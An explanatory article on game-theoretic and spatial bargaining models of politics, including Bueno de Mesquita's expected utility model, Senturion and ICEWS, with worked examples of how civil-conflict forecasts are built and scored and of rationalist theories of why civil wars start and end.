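# Game-theoretic and bargaining agent models of politics, and their record in predicting civil conflict

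## What do these models try to predict, and what goes into them?

Game-theoretic and bargaining agent models of politics are formal models, usually run on a computer, that treat a political dispute as a contest among parties pursuing their own interests. Each party, or agent, is a person, group or government represented by a few attributes and rules of behaviour. The model uses these to predict who will press whom for concessions, who will give way and, in some versions, whether anyone will fight. Political scientists have built such models since the 1970s. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the US Department of Defense have used them on questions ranging from trade policy to insurgency, and their builders report high rates of success. Critics, including Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring political experts' forecasts, doubt that those rates mean much.

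### Turning a question into a scale

In April 2003 a US-led invasion brought down Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. *Senturion* (Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues, 2006) describes a bargaining model of the same name. The researchers used it to predict whether soldiers of the old regular army would accept the new order or join an insurgency against it, and what followers of the Shiite cleric Muqtada al-Sadr would do.

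The analyst first represents the question as a line from full opposition to the US presence to full support for it, with neutrality in the middle. Experts on the country then list the stakeholders, meaning the agents with an interest in the issue and some ability to affect it. They give each stakeholder a position on the line and a few other scores. The table shows an example with invented numbers.

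| Stakeholder | Position (0 = full opposition, 100 = full support) | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam's security services | 5 | 40 | 95 | 38 |
| Former regular army | 35 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Al-Sadr's followers | 50 | 30 | 70 | 21 |
| Politicians back from exile | 90 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| United States | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |

A stakeholder's position is the point it publicly supports, which may differ from what it privately wants, since negotiators often ask for more than they hope to get. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita 2011) defines influence as the ability to persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Salience is how much the stakeholder cares about this issue compared with its other concerns, and so how much of its influence it will use. Multiplying influence by salience gives a rough measure of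 the weight behind a position, so a government that cares little about an issue can carry less weight than a less influential militia that cares about it a great deal.

Almost everything in the table is expert judgement. The models therefore don't need a large data set, but any mistakes the experts make about who matters and where they stand carry over into the forecast. Abdollahian and colleagues estimate that a forecast is useful for about two years, after which outside shocks are very likely to change the list of stakeholders.

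Movement along the line doesn't necessarily mean violence. If the former army moves from 35 to 10 during a simulation, the result shows only that it has become more hostile. The analyst has to decide whether that means its men take up arms, either by defining the bottom of the scale as armed resistance from the start or by interpreting the result afterwards.

### What the four theories supply

Abdollahian and colleagues draw their agents' rules from decision theory, game theory, microeconomics and spatial bargaining. A small example, again with invented numbers, shows what each contributes.

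Suppose the old army's commanders value driving out the foreign troops at 100 and defeat at 0, and that fighting reduces either value by 10. They put their chance of winning at 30%. Decision theory, the study of choice under risk, compares options by their expected utility, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. The expected utility of fighting is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 − 10 = 20. If the commanders value staying at home at 25, they stay at home.

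But their chance of winning depends on what others do. If al-Sadr's followers also fight, it rises to 40%, fighting is worth 30, and the commanders prefer to fight. If the same figures apply to al-Sadr's followers, they face the same calculation about the army. Game theory studies choices that depend on one another in this way. Its central concept is equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own. There are two equilibria here, one in which both groups stay at home and one in which both fight, and the figures don't determine which will occur.

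Microeconomics contributes costs, incentives and the use of scarce resources. If the occupying power paid former soldiers a pension, for example, the value of staying at home would rise from 25 to 35 for the army alone. Its commanders would then do better by staying at home than by fighting, even with allies. Al-Sadr's followers would have to fight by themselves, with an expected value of 20 compared with 25 for staying at home, so they would stay at home too and the violent equilibrium would disappear.

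Spatial bargaining models also allow outcomes between the two options each group has had so far. They treat outcomes as points on a line and assume that a stakeholder prefers points closer to its own position. For example, the United States might offer the army a role in the new state, in effect asking it to move from 35 to 60 instead of all the way to 100. The simulation repeats rounds of such offers and shifts until the stakeholders see nothing more to gain.

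Researchers dispute how far an equilibrium can serve as a forecast. Tetlock has pointed to a competition in the *Financial Times*, and *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) quotes and answers him. Readers chose a number between 0 and 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average choice. If everybody chose at random, the average would be 50 and the best answer 33. If everybody saw that, the best answer would be 22, and so on down to the equilibrium, zero. The average choice was about 19, so the winning number was 13. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the readers were trying to win a prize that many people might share, so some had reason to guess above zero to stand out from the crowd. This is only partly convincing, because a reader who expected everyone else to choose zero would have been certain to lose by choosing a higher number. The readers who chose higher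 numbers must have doubted that the others would reason all the way down to zero. Leaders of armed factions have the same doubts about each other, and Bueno de Mesquita's own forecasting models combine game theory with rules of thumb.

### Decisions, factions and violence

"Prediction" covers three different tasks in this field, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at another.

Most of the published record concerns what policy a government will adopt or what terms a negotiation will reach. The forecast is a point on a scale, and its error is naturally measured by its distance from the outcome, so a forecast of 60 is ten points off if the outcome is 70. Bueno de Mesquita gives a sample of 18 questions that analysts put to his model, many of them for the CIA. They include Egypt's policy towards Israel, the date of a presidential election in Brazil and the price of crude oil.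 None of the 18 is about whether a civil war or an insurgency will begin. The closest to forecasting an outbreak of violence is whether China would face serious internal instability in 1989. Another is how much support South Yemen would give to the insurgency in North Yemen, which is a decision by a neighbouring government.

Forecasts about a named faction, such as al-Sadr's followers, come closer to forecasting civil conflict. They are also harder to score, since "will become hostile" needs a threshold and a date. Even a correct forecast about one faction doesn't tell us how much fighting there will be, because a hostile movement may keep to demonstrations while a group missing from the model's list of actors starts shooting.

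Forecasts of the onset or level of violence in a country state whether a given kind of event will occur in a given place and period, often as a probability, and usually don't name any faction. Schrodt (2021), in *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, puts almost all forecasting of political conflict in this class.

Scoring predictions requires fixed definitions of the events being predicted. The most detailed set comes from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), a US military research programme that began in 2007. *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set* (Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) defines an insurgency as organised opposition that aims to overthrow the central government, and a rebellion as organised, violent opposition with substantial arms that seeks autonomy or independence from it. Two movements that fight in the same way can therefore be classed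 differently because of their aims. The data set has separate categories for ethnic or religious violence not directed at the government, international crises, and domestic political crises that fall short of insurgency or rebellion, such as disruptive strikes in a power struggle. For each country and month, it records whether each kind of event was under way.

Everyday usage is looser, and real cases can fall between categories. Iraqis who attacked American troops in 2003, for example, were fighting a foreign army when Iraq had no government of its own to overthrow. Researchers coding the data have to decide how to classify that fighting, and their decision affects whether a forecast counts as correct.

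### Where the models came from

The earliest system in this line is PRINCE (Programmed International Computer Environment), by the political scientists William Coplin and Michael O'Leary of Syracuse University. It began as a game, and in the version that Coplin and O'Leary deposited in a data archive as *PRINCE Project*, the computer played the Soviet Union, France, India and Pakistan against a human player. *Development and Presentation of a National War College Elective Course* (1971), written by Consolidated Analysis Centers Inc. for the Pentagon's research agency, includes a session in which students played it. The game led to a method for scoring each stakeholder's position, influence and interest in an issue. Abdollahian and colleagues object that the method could rank a proposal's political prospects but not predict an outcome, because the stakeholders never responded to one another.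 Coplin and O'Leary's *A systematic approach to political risk analysis for extractive industries* (1983), however, presented it to mining companies as a system for making political forecasts.

Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model, from the early 1980s, added interaction between stakeholders, who decide pair by pair whether to challenge each other. The CIA used a version called Policon. Senturion, which the US National Defense University began testing in 2002, belongs to the same family. ICEWS instead forecast violence country by country, combining statistical models with agent-based models, in which outcomes follow from many agents acting on rules and responding to one another. Some of the agent-based models simulated whole countries. ICEWS originally covered about two dozen countries in the US Pacific Command's area, according to Ward, Metternich and colleagues in *Stepping into the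 Future*. A later system, Lockheed Martin's *iCAST*, combines more than 80 models to produce six-month forecasts for 167 countries.

### How to score a forecast

Lockheed Martin advertises that iCAST is more than 90% accurate. Whether that is impressive depends on the base rate, or how often the event occurs in the cases considered.

*Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict* (Schrodt 2013) defines the three measures that ICEWS used. Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were correct. Recall is the share of actual crises that were correctly forecast. Precision is the share of forecast crises that occurred. We can compare three ways of forecasting on 100 country-months (ten countries over ten months, say), six of which have a crisis.

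| Method | Months with a warning | Crises caught | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no crisis" | 0 | 0 of 6 | 94% | 0% | undefined |
| Always answer "crisis" | 100 | 6 of 6 | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| A model that warns selectively | 10 | 4 of 6 | 92% | 67% | 40% |

Never issuing a warning gives the highest accuracy but misses every conflict. The model that warns selectively is slightly less accurate but far more useful. When Tetlock objected to Bueno de Mesquita's reported success rate of 90%, he pointed to two mindless methods. A weather forecaster can match that rate by always predicting no rain in Phoenix, and anyone can predict every war by always predicting war.

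The example is close to a real case. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy (2012), in *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, built a statistical model of crises in 25 countries, where a crisis occurred in about 6% of the half-month periods. Its accuracy usually exceeded 90%, but always predicting "no crisis" would have achieved that too. Tikuisis and colleagues concluded that the model's precision and recall were too low and erratic for practical use. ICEWS set targets of 80% for accuracy, 75% for precision and 80% for recall. At a base rate of 6%, any model that met the precision and recall targets would be about 97% accurate, so the accuracy target would be redundant.

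Precision and recall can also mislead, because conflicts persist from month to month. Suppose an insurgency begins in the thirteenth month of a ten-year record and lasts eight years. A no-change rule, which predicts that next month will be like this month, is wrong in only two of the 120 months and has 99% precision and recall. But it misses the start and the end, the only two months in which a forecast would have told anyone something new. Schrodt therefore describes onsets and cessations as the real challenge, and a serious test either scores them separately or compares the model with the no-change rule.

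Many forecasts are probabilities, and sorting them into yes and no discards information that the Brier score keeps. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In the example, always giving 0% scores 0.060, and always giving the base rate of 6% scores 0.056. If the selective model gives 40% in its ten months of warning and 2% in the other 90, which is close to how often crises occurred in each group, it scores 0.044. If it instead gives 90% in those ten months, it scores 0.069, which is worse than never warning. The increase is due entirely to overconfidence, since the model warns in the same months.

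Some reports of "80% accuracy" refer to another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen crisis than to a randomly chosen quiet case. Schrodt reports that conflict forecasts 6 to 24 months ahead reach an AUC of about 0.8 with remarkable consistency. Such a model ranks cases well, but most of its warnings may still be false alarms when crises are rare, so an AUC of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of its warnings come true.

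An ex ante forecast is recorded before the outcome is known. Bueno de Mesquita gave his newer model data from 1980 on about 100 countries and used it to forecast how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. He compared these forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. The no-change assumption had the smaller average error in the 1980s, and the model did better after 1990. The inputs were old, but the forecasts were not ex ante, because he built the model and chose its settings nearly twenty years after the Cold War ended, and hindsight may have shaped those choices.

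## Why do governments and rebels fight when a settlement would cost both less?

The Iraqi army commanders in the earlier example compared the expected utility of fighting with that of staying at home. Bueno de Mesquita's early work on wars between states relied on a similar comparison: war can be rational if both sides expect more from it than from peace. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that this leaves out negotiation. Because fighting is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to war, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to agree on one. Fearon was writing about states, but he and other political scientists later applied his explanations to civil wars.

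### The bargaining range

Suppose a government and a rebel movement dispute the revenue of a province, valued at 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The government would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost it 0.10 and the rebels 0.15. The government therefore expects 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 from a war, and the rebels expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Both do better under any settlement that gives the government between 0.50 and 0.75 and the rebels the rest.

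This set of settlements is the bargaining range. If p is the government's chance of winning, g its cost of fighting and r the rebels' cost, then a share x for the government lies within the range when

p − g < x < p + r.

The width of the range, 0.25 here, is the total cost of fighting. A change in military strength shifts the range without narrowing it. If the government's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.70 to 0.95, so a weak rebel movement should expect poor terms but not necessarily a war. A forecaster can therefore learn more from the military balance alone about the terms of a deal than about whether fighting will break out.

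Fearon's result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stake. Even when these assumptions hold, the two sides may fail to settle, either because they can't identify a deal they both prefer to fighting or because they can't trust each other to keep one.

### Private information

Each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't. Suppose a foreign state has secretly promised the rebels weapons, so the rebels put their chance of winning at 0.7, while the government still puts its chance at 0.6. After subtracting the costs of fighting, the rebels now want at least 0.55 of what is in dispute and the government wants at least 0.50. These shares add up to more than the whole.

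If the rebels told the government about the weapons, it would have little reason to believe them, because a movement with no such promise would make the same claim to get better terms. Proving the claim might help the government intercept the shipment. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and made no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, partly because Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces. Explaining this estimate to the Russians could have given away Japan's plan of attack.

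Uncertainty about the other side's costs can also lead to war. Suppose both sides agree on the 0.6, but only the rebels know what fighting would cost them, and the government thinks any figure between 0 and 0.30 is equally likely. The government makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Demanding 0.60 is safe, because even rebels who could fight at no cost would gain nothing by refusing the remaining 0.40. If it demands 0.70, the rebels will fight if their cost is below 0.10, a one-in-three chance. But the government's expected return rises to ⅓ × 0.50 + ⅔ × 0.70, or about 0.63, and no other demand does better. A rational government will therefore run a one-in-three risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

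Rebel leaders may not know their own strength. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models rebels as a loose alliance whose members may be unable to help or may leave the fighting to others. Leaders of such an alliance have little reliable information to share about its strength, even if they want to be honest.

If private information causes civil wars, they should start when the two sides disagree widely about their relative strength, as when a new movement has yet to prove itself in battle, and end once fighting has shown each side what the other can do. Many civil wars last too long to fit this explanation well. According to figures in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, while 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon has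 argued that after a few years the two sides in an insurgency usually know each other's capabilities and resolve quite well. Powell adds that better information can also make war more likely. For example, by the summer of 1939 Britain was increasingly sure of what Hitler wanted, and it preferred fighting to granting it.

However, mistaken optimism may last longer than Fearon suggests. In *On the Duration of Civil War*, Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004) compared three accounts of rebellion: an investment that pays off after the war, a business that pays during it, and a mistake in which military optimism keeps the two sides from recognising a settlement that would benefit both. Their evidence on how long wars last was incompatible with the investment account but consistent with the other two.

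### Commitment problems

Even if neither side has any secrets, they may fight when a settlement requires the rebels to disarm. If disarmament raised the government's chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.9, the government could expect 0.80 from fighting and would insist on at least that much, whatever it had promised. The rebels would get at most 0.20, less than the 0.25 they expect from fighting now, so they would fight. Both sides would be better off if the government could bind itself to taking 0.60, but nobody can enforce that promise.

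Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Leaving out his discounting of future payoffs, a settlement fails when

increase in what the government can secure by fighting > stake − what both sides can secure by fighting now.

In the example, the left side is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and the right side is 1 − (0.50 + 0.25) = 0.25. If disarmament raised the government's chance to only 0.8, the left side would be 0.20 and the rebels could still accept a deal. The speed of the shift in power also matters, because in Powell's full model the parties divide new revenue in every period. A gradual shift leaves time for compensation, while a large and sudden one doesn't.

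An advantage from striking first creates the same problem. Fearon shows that no peaceful division is stable if this advantage exceeds the combined costs of fighting. Suppose the government's probability of winning is 0.75 if it attacks by surprise and 0.45 if the rebels do. The difference of 0.30 exceeds the combined cost of 0.25, so under any division at least one side would do better by attacking.

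*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) considers disarmament the key difference between civil wars and wars between states. States keep their armies and borders when they make peace, but the parties to a civil war have to merge or disband their forces. However gradually they do so, at some point one of them can no longer defend itself. This vulnerability may also make rebels' aims more extreme. As *Civil War Termination* points out, a government can take back policy concessions once the rebels have disbanded, so rebels must often fight for everything or nothing.

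On this account, civil wars start when one side expects to lose power quickly, and they continue until one side wins or an outsider enforces a deal. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that theories of commitment problems explain how wars start better than how they end. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the side gaining strength doesn't limit its own future power, as states do when they create demilitarised zones. Governments in civil wars sometimes do something similar. Walter notes that the 1972 agreement in Sudan kept the two sides politically and militarily distinct, and needed only a weak guarantee from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie.

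### Indivisible stakes

Some stakes seem impossible to share. Only one person can be president, for example, and neither side may accept the other's candidate. Fearon considered this a logically sound explanation of war but rarely a convincing one, because the parties can usually compensate the loser or take turns. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. If the two sides drew lots for the presidency with odds of 60 to 40, they would expect payoffs of 0.60 and 0.40, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 from fighting. They don't agree to the draw because the loser could still take up arms. The implications for a war's length and ending are therefore the same as for other commitment problems. When both sides call a city or an office indivisible, a forecaster still needs to know whether anybody could enforce a way of sharing it.

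### Tests on civil wars

Walter tested the commitment argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years. She defined a guarantee as any promise by an outside power to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty, from a public pledge to a force of at least 10,000 soldiers. The table combines her results with her list of wars in which the parties held formal talks.

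| Course of the war | Number of wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Talks, without a guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No formal talks | 24 | 0 |

Walter compares six successes in the six wars with a guarantee to two in the 35 without one, which counts wars without talks as failures. Comparing only the wars with talks is fairer, and the gap is still large, at six out of six against two out of 11. The parties drafted at least a ceasefire in 16 of the 17 negotiations, but many couldn't make their agreement last. The two successes without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, also fit the theory, because the parties there had no organised armies to disband. During the talks on Rhodesia, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army than have a majority in parliament.

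These results have serious weaknesses as evidence of cause and effect. Outside powers may offer guarantees mainly when the parties are already close to peace, which would make the guarantee more a sign of success than its cause. Dwyer (2017) found in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about. Vietnam and Laos count as cases without a guarantee because foreign troops withdrew after the settlements, so the coding depends partly on later events. Walter also admits that very large deployments blur the line between a negotiated settlement and an imposed one. Walter's book *Committing to Peace* extends the study to 1992 and separates the decisions to negotiate, to compromise and to carry out the terms. It adds power-sharing to security guarantees as a condition for the last.

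*Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* (Fearon, 2004) reports that civil wars tended to be short when they grew out of coups or revolutions, were anti-colonial, or took place in Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union. Wars lasted longer when rebels sold contraband such as opium or diamonds, or when an ethnic minority fought over land with migrants whom the state supported. In Fearon's model, long wars result from changes in the state's strength, because a government that offers a region autonomy while it is weak may take it back when it recovers. The problem is worse when the government has a lasting interest in expanding into the region, and when either side can earn money while fighting. But Fearon built the model to explain these patterns, so they aren't an independent test of it.

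All of this evidence comes from wars that had already begun, and it concerns how long they lasted and how they ended. To forecast outbreaks, a researcher would also have to explain why many disputes never became wars.

### Does the theory put a limit on forecasting?

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that the theory of private information implies a limit on how well researchers can predict war. Suppose a researcher discovers that rebels with foreign bases have lower costs of fighting. If the government knows this too, it will offer such rebels more. Its offer therefore already reflects everything it knows, and whether war follows depends on what it doesn't know. A researcher who knows no more than the government can't tell which rebels will refuse. Gartzke compares this with share prices, which already reflect what investors know and so move only in response to surprises.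 He concluded that researchers may learn to predict crises, but their predictions of which crises will become wars will probably be little better than chance.

He supported this with a numerical example in which half of such crises end in war. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected the original proof, which had ignored the demanding state's own cost of war. In the example, two states dispute $100 and each has an even chance of winning. War would cost the state making the demand $20. The other state's cost is known only to itself and is equally likely to be anything from zero to C dollars. With the demanding state's cost included, the probability of war is ½ − 10/C, or zero if C is 20 or less. That gives 30% when C is 50 and 10% when C is 25.

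The correction weakens the case against forecasting, because the risk of war now depends on conditions that differ between crises. In the example of the government that doesn't know the rebels' costs, doubling its own cost of fighting from 0.10 to 0.20 cuts the risk from one in three to one in six. An outsider who sees the government's cost rise can therefore forecast a lower risk of war without knowing what the rebels will do. Coletta and Gartzke were less hopeful, arguing that researchers can hardly measure such costs and so don't know how many wars the theory predicts.

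Gartzke's argument therefore rules out certainty about a particular crisis, but it allows useful probabilities. The argument also matters less for forecasts over longer periods. If a government and a rebel movement have three confrontations in a year, each with fresh uncertainty and a one-in-three risk of war, the chance of at least one war is 1 − (⅔)³, or about 70%. A forecaster could be fairly confident that war would start within the year without having any idea which month.

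Yes-or-no scoring discards such probabilities. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) describes a study of conflicts between states in which a conventional statistical model predicted none of the conflicts and a neural network predicted 17% of them. The zero may mean only that the conventional model never put the risk above one half.

Gartzke accepts that forecasters can identify the many cases in which war is very unlikely. They can also see tension building. According to *Saving Human Lives* (2014), news about conflict usually increases well before wars between states, and researchers using only information available at the time could predict an onset within a few months "with up to 85% confidence". That figure doesn't show how many warnings were false alarms.

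Gartzke's conclusion also requires that leaders' beliefs be right on average. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of winning when an opponent stands firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. If leaders are regularly too optimistic, an outsider who knows this can predict better than they do. Gartzke acknowledges that an outsider who knows what both sides are hiding can also predict better. An intelligence agency might sometimes have that knowledge, as might the experts who supply the inputs for models that compute a position on a scale.

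The argument's most important gap for civil wars is that it covers only private information. Gartzke set commitment problems aside because he thought they produced rare and very costly wars between states, but he noted that they seem more prominent in civil wars. Outsiders can often anticipate these problems because disarmament deadlines and troop withdrawals are usually public. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva reports that, from 1816 to 2001, wars were more frequent when observable signs pointed to a large shift in the balance of power between two states. However, this evidence is about states, and many such shifts may still have passed peacefully.

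Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asks whether forecasts fail because models and data are poor or because conflict is partly unpredictable in principle. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* offers some evidence from Colombia and Indonesia, the countries with the richest local data. Using two decades of detailed records and hundreds of risk factors, machine-learning models reliably identified places with persistent violence a year ahead, but they predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. We would expect this pattern if Gartzke's argument were right, but also if the data lacked the right variables.

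## How does a spatial bargaining model calculate a political outcome?

The bargaining theory of civil war usually has two sides, but most political disputes have many more. Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model handles this by splitting the dispute into contests between pairs of stakeholders. Each stakeholder calculates whether it would gain by trying to pull each rival to its own position. Some rivals shift position in response, and the calculation is repeated from the new positions.

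Bueno de Mesquita described this procedure in parts over two decades, and his notation changed between publications. Scholz, Calbert and Smith combined the parts into a working program in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011). They worked for Australia's defence research organisation and wanted to know whether the model was a sound basis for software agents. The formulas below follow their reconstruction of the version he used from 1986 to 2002.

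### Ten governments and a date

Their main test case is an example Bueno de Mesquita published in 1994, in which ten European governments disagreed about how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars.

| State | Position (years) | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 0.16 | 80 | 12.8 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.08 | 80 | 6.4 |
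| Denmark | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Greece | 7 | 0.08 | 70 | 5.6 |
| Belgium | 7 | 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Ireland | 7 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.16 | 90 | 14.4 |
| France | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |
| Italy | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |

*An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)* (Wise, Lester and Efird, 2015) calls the last column exercised power. Exercised power is 24.8 for the states that wanted four years, 9.3 for those that wanted seven and 33.6 for those that wanted ten, a total of 67.7. The mean position, weighted by exercised power, is 500.3 ÷ 67.7 = 7.39 years. This calculation requires no theory of bargaining, so it is a useful baseline for judging what the model adds.

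### The winning position

The first step finds the position that would beat every other in a series of two-way votes. When the choice is between positions a and b, stakeholder k casts this many votes for a:

influence of k × salience of k × (distance from k to b − distance from k to a)

A negative result counts as votes for b. The formula assumes that actors put in effort in proportion to what they have at stake. A government that is indifferent between the two options stays out, and one with six years at stake pushes twice as hard as one with three.

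In a vote between seven years and ten, every state's position is exactly three years closer to one option than to the other, so only the weights matter. The states at four and seven prefer seven years and have a combined weight of 34.1, against 33.6 for the states at ten. Seven also beats four, by 42.9 to 24.8, so it is the winning position. With votes of this kind, the winner is always the weighted median.

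Seven years beats ten by a tiny margin. If the experts had put the UK's salience at 94 instead of 90, the weight behind ten years would have been 34.2 and the winning position would have moved from seven to ten. The same change would have moved the weighted mean only from 7.39 to 7.41.

### Whether to challenge a rival

Next, each stakeholder decides whom to challenge. Its chance of winning depends on what everybody else would do:

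P = votes for the challenger's position ÷ (votes for the challenger's position + votes for the target's position)

Suppose the UK considers challenging Germany. The states at 10 back the UK and the states at 4 back Germany. Greece, Belgium and Ireland are equally far from both and back neither. The UK's chance of winning is 33.6 ÷ (33.6 + 24.8) = 0.575. This assumes that third parties always help the side they are closer to, without relying on others to help instead or asking for something in return.

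The utility of each result depends only on distance. In the utilities below, d is the distance between the two positions as a share of the whole range of positions, and r is an exponent for the challenger's attitude to risk.

| Result | Value to the challenger | Value when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It wins, and the target adopts its position | 2 − 4(½ − d/2)^r | 2d |
| It loses, and adopts the target's position | 2 − 4(½ + d/2)^r | −2d |
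| It makes no challenge, and the target stays put | 2 − 4(½)^r | 0 |

Two more utilities of the same form cover the cases where this stakeholder does not challenge the target but the target moves anyway, either closer to the stakeholder or further away.

If s is the target's salience as a fraction of 1, then:

value of challenging = s × [P × win + (1 − P) × lose] + (1 − s) × win

The model treats salience as the probability of resisting a challenge. Germany's salience is 80, so it has an 80% chance of resisting and a 20% chance of giving in at once. On the first pass r is 1 for everyone, and the challenge is worth 0.8 × [0.575 × 2 − 0.425 × 2] + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64 to the UK.

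The alternative is to leave Germany alone:

value of not challenging = Q × (target stays) + (1 − Q) × [T × (target moves closer) + (1 − T) × (target moves away)]

Q is the probability that the target stays where it is. T is 1 if a move would bring the target closer to the challenger and 0 if it would take it further away. The model assumes that a player who moves without being forced will go towards the weighted median, where it is safer. Germany would move from 4 towards 7, which would bring it closer to the UK, so T is 1.

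Scholz and colleagues set Q at 1 for this example, so rivals never move unless challenged, and waiting gains nothing. The UK's expected utility is then 0.64 higher if it challenges than if it does not. Germany's expected utility of challenging the UK is 0.9 × [0.425 × 2 − 0.575 × 2] + 0.1 × 2 = −0.07.

Unlike Fearon's theory, the formulas don't include any losses from fighting. A challenger risks only having to adopt the other side's position, so challenges carry little risk. The Netherlands has just a 37% chance of beating Greece but still expects to gain 0.11 by challenging it, because Greece might not resist.

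### Guessing who takes risks

Nobody asks the experts how much risk each stakeholder will accept. The model infers it from the first pass. For each stakeholder, it adds up what all the others would expect to gain by challenging it. If S is this sum, and the largest and smallest sums belong to the most and least exposed stakeholders, then:

R = (2S − largest − smallest) ÷ (largest − smallest)

r = (1 − R/3) ÷ (1 + R/3)

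R runs from −1 for the safest stakeholder to 1 for the most exposed, so the exponent r falls from 2 to 0.5. An exponent above 1 makes a stakeholder cautious, because it then has more to lose from failure than to gain from success, while an exponent below 1 makes it willing to take risks. Scholz and colleagues remark that the 3 in the formula appears arbitrary.

The model assumes that people's positions reveal their attitude to risk. Bueno de Mesquita's *Predicting Politics* (2002) explains that decision makers care about the policy and about being seen to help form a winning coalition. Someone who wants the credit badly enough will cross to the other side of the median without being coerced. Someone who stays in a vulnerable position must care more about the policy, and so be willing to take risks for it.

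The emissions example shows how this inference can go wrong. With Q at 1, the others' expected gains add up to 7.54 against Luxembourg, the highest total, and 0.04 against the UK, the lowest. Luxembourg therefore gets an exponent of 0.5, which makes it the most risk-seeking of the ten. Denmark wanted the same date but gets an exponent of 1.45, which makes it cautious. The whole difference comes from salience, which is 20 for Luxembourg and 100 for Denmark. Others expect to beat Luxembourg easily because it hardly cares about the issue, and the formula treats that vulnerability as a willingness to take risks.

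The model then repeats the utility calculations with the new exponents, which can change the result. The UK's exponent is now 2, which raises the value it places on leaving things as they are from 0 to 1. Challenging Germany is still worth 0.64, so the UK prefers not to. Germany also prefers not to challenge the UK.

Stakeholders can also misjudge each other. For every pair, Bueno de Mesquita's model calculates what each side expects to gain and what each thinks the other expects to gain. That makes four calculations per pair, or 180 per pass with ten governments. Every stakeholder knows the others' influence, salience and stated positions, but not how they value the possible outcomes. In the reconstruction, each therefore assumes that its rival has the same attitude to risk as itself. This fits the broad sense of rationality used in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence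 Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011), which is that people do what they believe, perhaps mistakenly, to be in their best interest.

### From challenges to new positions

Each pair now falls into one of four classes, depending on what the two sides expect to gain from challenging each other.

| Class | What the two sides expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Both expect to gain | The side expecting more is favoured, and the other moves to its position |
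| Compromise | One expects a gain, and the other a smaller loss | The side expecting a loss moves part of the way |
| Capitulation | One expects a gain, and the other a larger loss | The side expecting a loss moves all the way |
| Stalemate | Both expect to lose | Neither moves |

On the second pass the UK and Germany are in stalemate, while Greece and the Netherlands are in conflict, with expected gains of 0.28 and 0.08. The UK and Greece reach a compromise, in which the distance that Greece moves is

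gap between the positions × (Greece's expected loss ÷ the UK's expected gain).

The UK expects to gain 0.045 and Greece expects to lose 0.038. Complete victory is worth up to 2 on this scale, so neither government has much reason to care about this contest. But the formula uses only the ratio of the two figures, 0.84, so Greece gives up about two and a half of the three years separating it from the UK. Greece would give up all three if its expected loss were slightly larger than the UK's gain, and the two would be in conflict if Greece expected a slight gain instead. Small errors in the inputs can therefore produce large moves.

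A stakeholder may receive several demands in the same round. In Bueno de Mesquita's account, the proposers best able to enforce their demands prevail, and among equally enforceable demands the stakeholder accepts the one that requires the smallest move. To turn this into a rule a computer could follow, Scholz and colleagues ranked equally enforceable demands by how much the stakeholder would have to concede, and suggested that it would otherwise concede to the rival with the highest expected utility.

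Each player then moves to the position it has accepted, and the next round begins with a new weighted median. According to *Predicting Politics*, bargaining ends when the next shift in the median would be too small to justify the delay of further talks. If the group decides by majority rule, the median at that point is the forecast.

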